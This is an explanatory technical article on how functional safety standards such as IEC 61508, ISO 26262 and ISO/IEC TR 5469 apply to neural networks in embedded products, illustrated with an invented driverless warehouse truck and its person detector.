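# Safety evaluation frameworks for AI in embedded-software products

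## Embedded products and the ways they change after release

Embedded products, such as cars, insulin pumps, industrial robots and aircraft, are physical products controlled by software on a built-in computer. A growing number run AI on that computer, often neural networks that interpret camera images or other sensor data. Before such a product goes on sale, somebody has to judge whether it is safe enough, and engineers, standards committees and regulators have written many frameworks for making that judgement. Most of the older frameworks assume that the product will change little after it is judged. Products with AI often change more than that, so it is unclear how long a favourable judgement remains valid.

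### What sets them apart from web services

The most obvious difference between embedded products and software such as a film-recommendation service is the risk of physical harm. A faulty infusion pump or forklift can kill someone. Safety engineers use the word *hazard* for a potential source of harm to people, property or the environment. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. A *safety function* is meant to bring the product to a safe state, or keep it there, with respect to a particular hazardous event. These terms come from IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety functions, also uses them. Its full text is also available as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and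 AI Systems* (2024).

The computer inside the product is also fixed at the design stage, so every later model has to fit its memory and processor, even though the product may stay in use for ten years or more. A web company can rent more servers if its model grows. The embedded model also has to answer on time, since a correct detection may be worthless if it arrives half a second late. The connection to the manufacturer is often unreliable, some sites keep their machines off the internet, and some owners postpone updates, so several software versions are usually in service at once.

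Because devices have limited memory, developers commonly train a network on large servers and then compress it for the device, for example by storing each parameter as an 8-bit integer instead of a 32-bit number. For a network with 50 million parameters, this cuts the storage from 200 megabytes to 50, but it also rounds every parameter. If the alarm threshold is 0.50, a person whom the original network scored at 0.51 may score 0.49 on the device and go unreported. The compiler that translates the network for a particular chip can have similar effects, and the Bureau of Indian Standards text lists compilers among the elements of a machine-learning system. Test results for the trained network are therefore only indirect evidence about the network in the product.

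### A driverless warehouse truck

The example throughout is an invented product, a driverless truck that carries pallets around a warehouse where people also walk. Real machines come close to it. iVT International reported that the German manufacturer Jungheinrich planned a launch in the second half of 2026 for its EAC 212a, a mobile robot that uses AI to detect loads and carries up to 1,200 kg. NVIDIA describes an autonomous forklift that is monitored by fixed cameras and works at full speed until a person enters the area.

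The warehouse truck has a forward-facing camera, wheel-speed sensors, and a pressure-sensitive bumper that stops the truck on contact. A neural network, called the detector, scores each camera frame for the presence of a person. If the score exceeds a set value, the controller performs the safety function, which is to stop the truck by cutting the drive power and applying the brakes. The detector is a *frozen model*, meaning its parameters do not change while the truck is in use.

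The parts depend tightly on each other. Suppose the truck travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to start braking after capturing an image, and then slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 0.6 metres before braking starts and 1 metre while braking, and takes 1.3 seconds in total to stop. *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) assumes a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second for workers in a factory hall. At that speed, a person walking towards the truck would cover about 2.1 metres before it stopped, so the detector must recognise people at least 3.7 metres away. A new model that is more accurate but takes a tenth of a second longer would increase that distance to just over 4 metres.

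The manufacturer has 500 of these trucks in service, each running 5,000 hours a year, for a fleet total of 2.5 million hours. A dangerous failure that occurs once in a million hours would happen two or three times a year. The manufacturer also releases a new version of the detector every month.

The safety standard for such machines is ISO 3691-4, *Industrial trucks — Safety requirements and verification* (2023), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It covers more than the vehicle, because a driverless truck system can include external parts such as traffic control and floor markings, and the condition of the operating zone significantly affects safety. The standard excludes the additional hazards of freezers and public areas, so moving a truck into a cold store takes it outside the standard's coverage even if the truck itself is unchanged.

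### How a safety evaluation works

Industries use different terms, but most evaluations follow roughly the same sequence. The manufacturer first describes a configuration, which consists of the hardware, the software version, the model's parameters, and the *operational design domain* (the conditions in which the product should work). For AI the list is long, and the IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends configuration control over data, operating systems, third-party code and the AI tools themselves.

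The manufacturer next looks for hazards and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. For each serious hazard, it sets requirements, often with an integrity level, which is the degree of confidence required in the safety function. It then collects evidence from analysis, tests and reviews. In many industries, this evidence supports a *safety case*, a structured argument that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. Finally, an assessor from the manufacturer or an outside body accepts the argument or sends it back.

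Kurzidem and colleagues went through most of this sequence at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems in Munich, using a fixed robot arm that must stop for people. The hazard was a collision between the arm and a worker, so they required that forceful collisions be improbable. From this they derived a limit for the network that detects people, whose missed detections had to stay below 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. They tested the network on 2,520 camera frames with 7,532 labelled people, many of them deliberately hard to see. It missed 1,897 of them, or about 25%.

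That is far too many, so Kurzidem and colleagues calculated what would happen if the system combined nine frames in a row. The chance of missing a person in all nine is 0.2518⁹, or about 4 in a million. As they point out, this holds only if the misses are statistically independent, and their results suggest they are not. One of the difficult cases was a worker bending down to tie a shoe, and a network that misses this pose in one frame will probably miss it in the next eight. The result is also a probability per nine-frame decision, while the limit is a rate per hour, a difference they do not discuss. If ten people an hour approach the arm, 4 in a million becomes 4 in 100,000 per hour, which is over the limit. The paper ends with possible remedies and the prospect of another development round, with the system still well short of an assessor's approval.

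Missing the person tying their shoe is a *systematic failure*, meaning that it comes from the design, specification or production and can be removed only by changing these. Replacing the camera with an identical one would not help.

The whole sequence involves two kinds of checking. *Verification* establishes whether the product meets its specified requirements, for instance whether the truck brakes within 1.3 seconds. *Validation* establishes whether a product that meets those requirements is safe in its intended use. A truck can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements don't include detecting people on the floor. Machine-learning developers use "validation" to mean a check during training that helps them decide when to stop, so a supplier's "validated model" may have had no safety validation.

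### Standards, laws, certificates and voluntary schemes

A *standard* is a technical document from a recognised body such as ISO or IEC. Companies need not follow it unless a law, a regulator or a customer's contract requires it. A *law* binds everyone who sells in its territory. European product laws typically demand a *conformity assessment*, a procedure that shows the product meets the legal requirements. Following a recognised standard is often the easiest way to pass it. A *voluntary scheme* is a framework that a company adopts by choice, perhaps to reassure buyers or to organise its own work. The IET guidance warns that following it alone may not be enough to comply with the law.

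A *certificate* is an assessor's statement that a particular product met particular standards. New Equipment Digest's *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* reported that the Norwegian company Sonair announced one in June 2026 for an ultrasonic sensor for mobile robots. The certificate covers the sensor up to a stated integrity level, but a robot maker who buys the sensor still has to show that the robot stops in time. The forklift that NVIDIA describes has weaker backing, since the testing company TÜV Rheinland inspected its safety concept, which is less than certifying a finished machine.

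### Five kinds of change

An assessor accepts one configuration, for stated conditions, on the evidence available at the time. The configuration, the conditions and the evidence can all change later. Distinguishing five kinds of change is useful because they undermine different parts of the original decision.

*Drift* is a change in the inputs, or in what counts as the right output, that makes an unchanged model perform worse. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives examples of both. Seasons, lighting or a replacement sensor with a different voltage can alter the inputs. The right output changes if a machine starts to run faster and the safe distance to its operator grows, but the model still outputs the old distance. Drift would affect Jungheinrich's EAC 212a if a customer switched to pallets unlike those in its training data, and new work clothing might be enough to cause it in the warehouse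 truck. Drift is easy to overlook because the configuration on file still matches the truck exactly. But the evidence no longer holds, because the test images have stopped resembling the warehouse, and for the faster machine the requirement is also out of date.

An *update* is a new software or model version that the manufacturer tests and sends to products already sold. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States through an over-the-air update that added checks on the driver's attention. After an update, the product in service runs a different version from the one that was assessed. It is hard to tell how much of the old evidence still applies to a neural network, because retraining a detector on images of kneeling people can change how it responds to standing people. The list of hazards usually still applies, unless the update adds a function or raises the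 top speed.

In *bounded adaptation*, the product changes some of its own parameters within limits fixed before sale. Insulet's Omnipod 5 insulin pump, for example, uses the wearer's recent insulin use to recalculate their baseline insulin rate at each change of pod. After a few weeks, two initially identical pumps will have different settings. The assessor's decision can remain valid if the assessor approved the whole permitted range and the evidence covers it. This condition is hard to meet when several parameters change together, because the worst combination may not be at the edge of the range, where engineers would look first.

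*Open-ended learning* has no fixed end point, and nobody can fully describe the resulting behaviour in advance. Examples with a safety function are hard to find, partly because standards mostly exclude such learning from safety functions. The nearest familiar product is probably Sony's robot dog aibo, whose behaviour develops according to how its owner treats it. A warehouse truck that retrained its detector every night on the day's images would be a clearer case. Its evaluation would fail at the first step because there would be no stable configuration to describe, and any test results would become less valid as the truck's behaviour moved away from what the testers saw. New hazards could also appear. In an example from TR 5469, a camera system rewarded for detecting people might learn to follow the people it has already found and miss events elsewhere.

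The last kind, *supplier change*, originates in another company. Volkswagen's voice assistant IDA passes some questions to ChatGPT through the supplier Cerence, so a new model on the remote servers can change the answers without changing any file in the car. The assistant does not steer the car, so little is at stake for safety. The risk would be greater if the warehouse truck consulted a remote vision model before deciding to drive on. The manufacturer might then not know that its configuration record had become wrong, and so would not know when to start retesting. A contract that fixes the model version would help for as long as the supplier keeps that version running.

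In practice, these kinds of change occur together. The truck's manufacturer sends monthly updates largely because warehouses change over time, and each version runs for only about 208,000 fleet hours before the next one replaces it. That is too little time to learn much about a failure expected once in a million hours.

### The frameworks and their status

No single framework covers all of this. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) explains that even within the car industry, the work falls under several standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, ISO 21448 covers functions that work as designed but perform too poorly for the situation, and ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance specific to AI. Factories and warehouses have no settled equivalent of ISO/PAS 8800, so Kurzidem and colleagues borrowed it from the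 car industry.

Several of the texts are also under revision. Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026. Its software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), adds requirements on regression testing (repeating earlier tests after a change) and a separate annex on data-driven systems. The third edition could be published in early 2027, according to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. A twelve-week ballot on a draft of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, the ISO 26262 series, opened on 14 October. TS 22440 is due to supplement TR 5469 with actual requirements, but one part of TS 22440, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April. The European Union's AI Act applies in part and takes full effect in 2028, according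 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

| Framework | Issuing body | Sector | Status in December 2026 | Mainly judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | IEC | General industry | 2010 edition in force; third edition past its vote | Product |
| ISO 26262 | ISO | Road vehicles | 2018 edition in force; new draft in ballot | Product |
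| ISO 21448 | ISO | Road vehicles | Published 2022 | Product |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | ISO | Road vehicles | Published December 2024 | Model |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | ISO and IEC | General industry | Published January 2024; guidance only | Model |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | ISO and IEC | General industry | In draft | Model |
| ISO 3691-4 | ISO | Driverless industrial trucks | 2023 edition in force | Product |
| UL 4600 | UL Standards & Engagement | Autonomous vehicles and other products | First published 2020 | Product |
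| Guidance on change control plans for AI | US Food and Drug Administration | Medical devices | Final guidance issued 2024 | Product and its planned changes |
| UN Regulation No. 156 | United Nations Economic Commission for Europe | Vehicle software updates | In force since 2021 | Organisation and product |
| Machinery Regulation | European Union | Machinery | Adopted 2023; not yet fully applicable | Product |
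| AI Act | European Union | All sectors | Partly applicable; full effect in 2028 | Product and model |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | All sectors | Published 2023 | Organisation |
| AI Risk Management Framework | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | All sectors | First published 2023; voluntary | Organisation |

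## Hazard analysis and integrity levels in functional safety standards

Committees in several industries have adapted IEC 61508, including as ISO 26262 for cars and IEC 62061 for machinery. The second edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, two years before deep neural networks began to win image-recognition contests. It covers a product's whole life, from the first list of hazards to changes made years after the sale. The early steps work for products with AI much as they do for others, but problems arise when developers have to show that the software is good enough.

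### From hazards to safety functions

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), lecture notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes the standard's life cycle of 16 phases. Engineers begin by defining the boundary of the *equipment under control*, the machine that could cause harm, without its safety functions. For the warehouse truck, this is the vehicle with its motor, forks and ordinary driving software. The engineers leave out the stop function because they first need to know how dangerous the truck would be without it.

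Engineers next identify hazardous events, such as the truck hitting a person, dropping a pallet or trapping somebody against a rack. Where the risk is unacceptable, they specify a safety function and divide the necessary risk reduction among several measures. Barriers along the walkways, a lower top speed and the pressure-sensitive bumper can each provide part of the reduction, and the camera-based stop function must provide the rest. The amount of risk reduction required of the stop function determines its safety integrity level (SIL).

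### Choosing a SIL for the truck

For a safety function that a product needs continuously or at least once a year, each SIL corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. The last column below applies Lundteigen's ranges to the truck fleet's 2.5 million operating hours a year.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Dangerous failures in the truck fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 to 25 a year |
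| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One every 4 years to 2.5 a year |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | One every 4 to 40 years |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | One every 40 to 400 years |

Part 5 of the standard illustrates several quantitative and qualitative ways to choose a level, and the choice among them depends on the sector and the circumstances (IEC, 2010). For a quantitative example, suppose the truck's manufacturer accepts at most one serious injury per 100 million truck-hours, or one every 40 years across the fleet. People cross the truck's path several times an hour, so if the stop function failed, someone would be in the way almost at once. Suppose also that nine out of ten people would step aside, and that the bumper would prevent serious injury in nine out of ten of the remaining cases. Then one failure in a hundred injures someone seriously, and the limit for the stop function is 10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.1 × 0.1) = 10⁻⁶ dangerous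 failures per hour, which requires SIL 2.

The result depends heavily on the two assumed fractions. If the bumper is useless against a fully loaded truck at 2 metres per second, the limit falls to 10⁻⁷ and the function needs SIL 3. The other fraction is also doubtful, because the worker tying a shoe, one of the hard cases for Kurzidem and colleagues, is unlikely to jump aside. Multiplying the fractions assumes that the people the camera misses are as alert as everyone else.

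This calculation does not depend on how the detector works. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020), writing from the perspective of a railway manufacturer and a testing company, treat the control system as a black box when choosing the SIL, so the level would be the same for a neural network as for a light barrier. In practice, a machine builder would probably use the machinery standards, IEC 62061 or ISO 13849, and Lundteigen notes that builders may use either.

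### How ISO 26262 assigns a level

Under ISO 26262, car makers rate each hazardous event instead of starting from an accepted injury rate. They rate severity from S1 (light or moderate injuries) to S3 (probably fatal), exposure from E1 (very rare driving situations) to E4 (common ones), and controllability from C1 (almost any driver could avoid the harm) to C3 (many could not). A table in the standard converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Adding the three numbers gives the same result, with a total of 10 meaning ASIL D, the strictest, 9 meaning C, 8 meaning B and 7 meaning A. Events with lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

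A fault that switches off both headlights on an unlit road could cause the car to leave the road at speed, so the severity is S3. Many drivers spend a few per cent of their driving time on unlit roads at night, which gives E3. Most could brake to a stop in their lane, which gives C2. The total is 8, so the lighting control needs ASIL B. If the same car spent most of its time on unlit roads, exposure would rise to E4 and the level to ASIL C.

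Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that car makers assign the ASIL to a safety goal, and the more detailed requirements derived from that goal inherit it. They also warn that drivers may come to trust an automated function too much, stop watching the road and lose some of their skill. A controllability rating made before the car was sold could then become too optimistic, even though the car and the traffic have not changed.

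### Numbers for hardware, process for software

Engineers can't predict when a single brake relay or image sensor will fail, but a large population of identical parts fails at a fairly steady rate. They can therefore set numerical targets for these *random hardware failures* and add up the rates. If the truck's camera has 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, its computer 3 × 10⁻⁷ and its brake circuit 1 × 10⁻⁷, the total is 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the SIL 2 range. The standard also specifies how many hardware faults the system must tolerate. During operation, engineers recalculate the rates from recorded failures and, if necessary, test or replace parts more often.

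Software failures are systematic because software does not wear out, every copy contains the same faults, and a fault causes a failure whenever the input that triggers it arrives. The failure rate depends on how often the product meets those inputs, so no parts catalogue can give it. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 therefore rely on the way developers work instead of a measured error rate. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) states the underlying principle that enough rigour in development reduces the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

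Lundteigen recounts that safety systems used relays until the 1980s, and that many engineers opposed replacing them with programmable controllers for reasons that sound familiar today. They thought software was opaque, too easy to change, full of faults that could stay hidden for years, and lacking in mature development methods. The first edition of IEC 61508, published in 1998, gave the industry an agreed development process.

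In that process, developers refine the safety requirements into a software architecture, then into modules and finally into code. They then test the modules, the integrated software and the complete system against the corresponding descriptions. Tables grade the techniques for each step at each SIL as highly recommended, recommended, not recommended, or having no recommendation either way. For example, checking for error-prone parts of a programming language has no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. Manufacturers turn such entries into rules for their customers. For its AC 800M controller, ABB allows one graphical language only up to SIL 2 and prohibits loops in another when it is used for safety functions.

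Omron's *Is It Necessary To Choose Techniques And Measures From Those Recommended*, a supplier's guide to compliance, explains that developers may choose techniques outside the tables and that no formula for combining techniques guarantees safe software. The last steps before use are validation of the installed system and an independent functional safety assessment.

The truck's hardware total of 6 × 10⁻⁷ excludes the detector's mistakes. It would stay the same even if the network missed one person in four, because the standard treats such misses as software problems that the development process should have prevented. To account for these misses, Braband and Schäbe propose allocating part of the budget for random failures to the AI. For the truck, the SIL 2 limit leaves 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or about one dangerous miss a year across the fleet.

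The proposal usefully estimates a failure rate for the component most likely to fail. But a network's misses are systematic, unlike a relay's failures. Braband and Schäbe accept that every copy of the network must work in an environment similar to the one it was trained for. A rate estimated in one warehouse could therefore be wrong in another, or become wrong in the same warehouse as conditions drift.

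### Why a trained network fits the process poorly

A developer can specify a brake controller almost line by line, but nobody can specify how to recognise a person that way. Salay and colleagues point out that categories such as "pedestrian" are hard to define completely with rules, which is largely why developers use machine learning. Training images are a poor substitute for a specification because they cover only some cases and may contain few of the dangerous ones. Partial specifications can still help. For example, if no pedestrian is taller than nine feet, software can discard any pedestrian detection above that height.

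Requirements are also harder to trace in a neural network. An assessor can trace the requirement to brake within 3.7 metres to the few lines of code that compare distances. The network's response to kneeling people is spread over millions of parameters, and no subset of them corresponds to a requirement about kneeling. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 partly addresses this by pointing to existing standards for protective sensors, which break person detection into measurable functions, such as returning a value within a stated tolerance for a certain number of pixels. Developers can trace these functions whatever the technology, but this seems to help more with the sensor than with determining whether the pixels show a person.

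Code coverage, the share of the program that the tests have executed, works least well for a detector. For the brake controller, full branch coverage at least shows that the tests exercised every branch. A typical detector performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photograph of an empty aisle can execute nearly all of its code, and the tests could reach almost 100% coverage without ever including a person.

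Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262 remains usable despite these problems, weighting each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If a model has no specification but people can interpret it, about half of the verification methods, such as reading through the design and the code, and half of the testing methods remain usable. If it has a specification but people can't interpret it, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods do. They scored the two problems separately, but a person detector usually has both, so less of the standard probably applies to it than either estimate suggests.

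The earlier paper by Salay and colleagues, now mainly of historical interest, examined the first edition of ISO 26262, from 2011. They counted 75 software techniques, 34 of them for individual software units, and found that about 40% of those 34 did not apply to machine learning at all. One example is the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose. They recommended that the standard describe techniques by their intent. They also advised against networks that turn camera images directly into steering commands, because these have no stable components for an assessor to examine.

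Other researchers doubt that adapting the tables is enough. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), from the German ExamAI project, argues that fixed rules linking a SIL to a set of measures can hardly work for machine learning, and that developers should instead justify their measures case by case. The IET guidance similarly expects alternative safety arguments where AI methods differ from the recommended ones.

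### What the 2010 edition contains about AI

The software part of the standard, IEC 61508-3, has two relevant entries in Table A.2, which covers software architecture. One is "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" and the other is "Dynamic reconfiguration", which in conventional systems means moving functions to the remaining hardware after a fault. Both have the same grades:

| Entry in Table A.2 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
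|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence – fault correction | No recommendation either way | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Dynamic reconfiguration | No recommendation either way | Not recommended | Not recommended | Not recommended |

Many readers take the first entry to cover AI in general. An engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices reads it this way in the blog post *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, and Lundteigen concludes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. Sovrano and Masetti (2022) write in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* that the standard practically forbids AI in much critical infrastructure. They link the grade to five properties that AI may compromise: correctness against the specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity, predictable behaviour and a testable design. In *AI at work*, Becker, Junginger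 and colleagues (2021) describe the entry more narrowly, as concerning AI functions for error correction.

The wording supports the narrower reading. The entry names fault correction and is listed with error-detecting codes, retries after a fault and similar ways of coping with faults. Part 7 of the standard, which explains the techniques, describes AI that helps to forecast and correct faults, using rules that "might be derived directly from the specifications". That sounds much more like the expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s than a network trained on photographs. Braband and Schäbe likewise conclude that an AI component that performs the control function itself is a feature of the system, not a reaction to a fault in it.

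This gives the truck's manufacturer only limited help. Even if the AI entry does not apply to the detector, all the other tables do, and they still call for a specification, traceability and readable code. The general objections of Lundteigen and of Sovrano and Masetti therefore mostly still hold, even if their reading of the entry is too broad.

"Not recommended" is weaker than a ban. Omron explains that a developer who uses such a software technique should set out the reasons during safety planning and agree them with the assessor. For hardware techniques with the same rating, the developer must record the reasons. A manufacturer could therefore put a neural network into a SIL 2 function if the assessor accepted the justification, though a cautious assessor may well refuse.

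The entry on dynamic reconfiguration matters more for products that learn. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) treats learning itself as dynamic reconfiguration. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 distinguishes between an individual robot that reconfigures its own parameters by learning during use and regular updates that go through a managed process. The truck's monthly updates are acceptable under this distinction. Nightly retraining on board would not be, and at SIL 2 it would need a special justification. TR 5469 lists both entries as under review for future editions.

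### The review in Annex A of TR 5469

Annex A of TR 5469 goes through the software tables of IEC 61508-3 technique by technique. It covers only AI elements that can meet existing functional safety standards, which may exclude the truck's detector. It also separates elements that are the same in every application, such as the code libraries that run a network, from elements specific to one use, above all the trained model. These are some of its findings:

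| Technique | Finding for AI elements |
|---|---|
| Tracing system requirements to software requirements | Works for general-purpose elements; sometimes difficult for a model |
| Coding standards and restricted languages | Suitable for the libraries; very difficult for the model |
| Full structural code coverage | Possible for the code, but less informative than usual |
| Formal proof | Possible for parts of the code, hardly for the whole application |
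| Limits on module size | Should count network nodes, connections or layers, not lines |
| Graceful degradation | Possible when the output becomes less certain |
| Software design without stored state | Not appropriate |
| Black-box testing, configuration management | Applicable |

Annex A gives a much more favourable overall result than the analysis by Salay and colleagues because it includes the conventional code around the model, where most techniques work. It therefore marks most techniques as applicable, but the ones it rates as very difficult to use on the model itself are largely the code-oriented techniques that Salay and colleagues rejected.

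"Applicable" is also a weak standard, since testers can apply black-box testing to anything with inputs and outputs. Annex A does not indicate how many test images would be enough for SIL 2. The unexplained rejection of stateless software design is puzzling, because a frozen detector that scores each frame separately needs no memory of earlier frames.

### Changing the software after the assessment

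IEC 61508 has a procedure for changes that works well for conventional software. Suppose engineers want the truck to keep its brakes on for two seconds after each stop. They begin with an *impact analysis*, which identifies the parts of the software and the safety evidence that the change affects. The rest of the evidence remains valid. They search the code and find that one brake module uses the timer and that the route planner waits for that module. They then return to the earliest affected life-cycle phase, here the design of the brake module, and work forward. They re-verify the changed module and then the route planner. Finally, they either revalidate the complete system or run regression tests on the functions that worked before the change, and they record the new configuration.

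The analysis can also require engineers to revisit much earlier work. Lundteigen gives the example of changing a setpoint, the value at which a safety function acts, which may force engineers to revise the hazard and risk assessment. The detector's alarm threshold of 0.50 is such a setpoint. Lowering it would detect more people but also cause more unnecessary stops, and a truck that brakes hard for no reason might drop its load.

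For the detector that the manufacturer retrains every month, the procedure's impact analysis is quick but nearly useless, because any of the network's parameters may have changed and nobody can tell which behaviour each change affects. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a structurally different network even from the same data, which makes it hard to reuse parts of an earlier assessment. The engineers therefore have to treat the whole detector as new after each retraining.

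They can still limit the change to the detector. If the new version accepts the same images, answers as quickly and outputs a score with the same meaning, the existing evidence for the brake controller and the hardware calculation remains valid. The hazard analysis and the SIL 2 requirement also still apply, as long as the truck's task and surroundings are the same. They need to check all three conditions each month, including the meaning of the score, because a retrained network may give 0.45 to people who used to score 0.55. If the manufacturer has added images of new work clothing, they have to return to an earlier step, the requirements for the training data.

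For the detector itself, the engineers have to repeat all the tests. Suppose the test images contain 10,000 people, of whom the old version missed 100 and the new one misses 80. The new version may have detected 50 of the people the old one missed, but missed 30 whom the old one detected. In conventional software, a test that used to pass and now fails usually indicates a fault that someone should fix, but a few such losses are normal in a retrained network, and the procedure has no rule for deciding whether 50 gains justify 30 losses. The answer may depend on who the 30 are. If most of them use wheelchairs, the new version has introduced a systematic failure that the total doesn't show.

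On a monthly schedule, if testing and the assessor's review take three weeks, one week is left for collecting images and training. The next version would be due before the last one is approved if testing and review took six weeks. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards text, recommends planning for foreseeable changes during development, with a protocol that defines what happens when the model changes. This should reduce the time spent deciding what to do each month, although the tests are still required.

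Someone also has to start the procedure. The manufacturer does this for a monthly update, but drift can make the detector worse without anyone proposing a change. TR 5469 therefore adds detected anomalies and changed demands to the events that can trigger a modification, which helps only if somebody is watching for them. If each truck instead retrained itself every night, it would produce its own new detector, and the manufacturer would have to carry out up to 500 impact analyses and 500 rounds of testing before the next shift.

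## How standards classify AI components and restrict learning in use

ISO/IEC TR 5469 avoids the problem of 500 separately trained detectors by limiting which AI components may learn while the product is in use. The limit depends on the component's role, so the manufacturer must first classify each component on two scales. The *usage level* describes how closely the AI is involved in a safety function, and the *technology class* describes how far engineers can show that it is safe using existing methods.

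### Usage levels and technology classes

The table pairs the usage levels in the Bureau of Indian Standards text with parts that the warehouse truck might have.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example in the truck |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Belongs to the safety-related system and can make its decisions automatically | The detector that triggers the stop |
| A2 | Belongs to the safety-related system but makes no automatic decisions | A network that reports dirt on the camera lens |
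| B1 | Helps only in development; the resulting function can decide automatically | A network that labels the detector's training images |
| B2 | Helps only in development; the resulting function does not decide automatically | A tool that helps to write the fault display |
| C | Stands outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A route optimiser that sends trucks down busier aisles |
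| D | Stands outside the safety function and cannot affect it | Software that forecasts pallet orders |

Level C also includes AI that reduces the risk further but whose failure would not make the risk unacceptable. For example, a network that sounds a horn when people are nearby would qualify if the SIL calculation did not include the horn's risk reduction.

Developers can build and review a class I component under existing functional safety standards. Those standards meet only some of the safety requirements for a class II component, but developers can identify other methods to meet the rest. Nobody knew of adequate methods for class III components when TR 5469 came out in January 2024.

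A single component usually has parts in different classes. TR 5469 puts a neural network's code libraries in class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III. A model learned from data can still be class I. If the truck's engineers fit a formula with two coefficients to brake tests, they can check both coefficients against the physics of braking and then treat the formula as ordinary engineering knowledge.

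The class also depends on the state of the art and on the application. A newly published test method could move a network from class III to class II without any change to its parameters, and the extra methods work better in some applications than in others. So a manufacturer cannot look up the class of its detector at the start of a project. It knows that the detector is in class II only after it has found the extra methods and shown that they are good enough. Based on the test results of Kurzidem and colleagues, a person detector would arguably still be in class III.

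TR 5469 describes a procedure for choosing the extra requirements for class II. It divides an AI system into stages for acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data (which includes training), and processing inputs to produce outputs. For each stage, developers name the properties they want, choose methods that address them and set acceptance criteria. The truck's training images, for instance, should cover every posture. Developers might check this by counting the images for each combination of posture and lighting, with a minimum count for each as the criterion. The criteria must also fit into an overall argument based on a principle of acceptable risk, such as keeping it as low as reasonably practicable. Developers confirm the criteria during development, so the procedure assumes that training ends at some point.

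Crossing the two scales gives the following result:

| Usage level | Class I | Class II | Class III | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 to C | Existing risk reduction concepts | Additional requirements, chosen for the case | No adequate methods known in January 2024 | Not possible |
| D | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing risk reduction concepts | Existing risk reduction concepts | Possible |

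The original table has a separate row for each level, but the wording for class II is identical from A1 to C, so it doesn't show how much less evidence a level C component needs than a level A1 component. TR 5469 presents the table only as an example classification, and manufacturers and assessors still have to agree on the amount of evidence.

### Classifying three parts of the truck

The detector is the easiest component to classify. It is part of the safety-related system and triggers the stop without human approval, so it is at level A1. Its libraries are in class I, and its trained model is in class II at best.

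The dirt-detecting network is part of the same system but only sends a message to the maintenance staff, which makes it level A2. TR 5469 adds that the evaluation can change with the importance of the diagnosis. A missed smear matters little if the staff clean every lens each morning anyway. But if the customer has stopped the daily cleaning because of the network, a missed smear can block much of the detector's view, and the network needs nearly as much evidence as the detector itself. A version that could stop the truck on its own would probably be level A1.

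The route optimiser fits level C because its routes determine how often people are in front of the truck, and TR 5469 gives a changed demand on a safety system as its example of that level. It may look like a level D logistics tool because it chooses aisles and has no access to the brakes.

Suppose four people an hour enter the truck's path and the detector misses one in ten million. The result is 4 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, exactly what the SIL 2 limit allows after hardware failures are counted. The optimiser then starts sending the truck on a shortcut past the packing tables, where 12 people an hour step into its path. Although the detector has not changed, dangerous misses rise to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which exceeds the SIL 2 limit of 10⁻⁶ even without the hardware failures.

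To bring the optimiser down to level D, the manufacturer would have to make sure it cannot affect the stop function. Isolating the AI in a "sandbox", a closed-off software environment that TR 5469 mentions, would not help here because the optimiser affects the stop function through the movement of trucks and people. A fixed map of permitted aisles, which the optimiser cannot edit, would be more useful. The SIL calculation would then have to assume that the truck always drives in the busiest permitted aisle.

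### Why learning has to end before sale

Two footnotes to the classification table contain the rule on learning. At levels A1 to C, the AI may learn only offline, during development. At level D, it may also learn online, while the product is running. The rule depends only on the usage level, so at level A1 it applies equally to a class I formula and a deep network. The manufacturer's monthly retraining counts as development, but nightly retraining on the truck does not.

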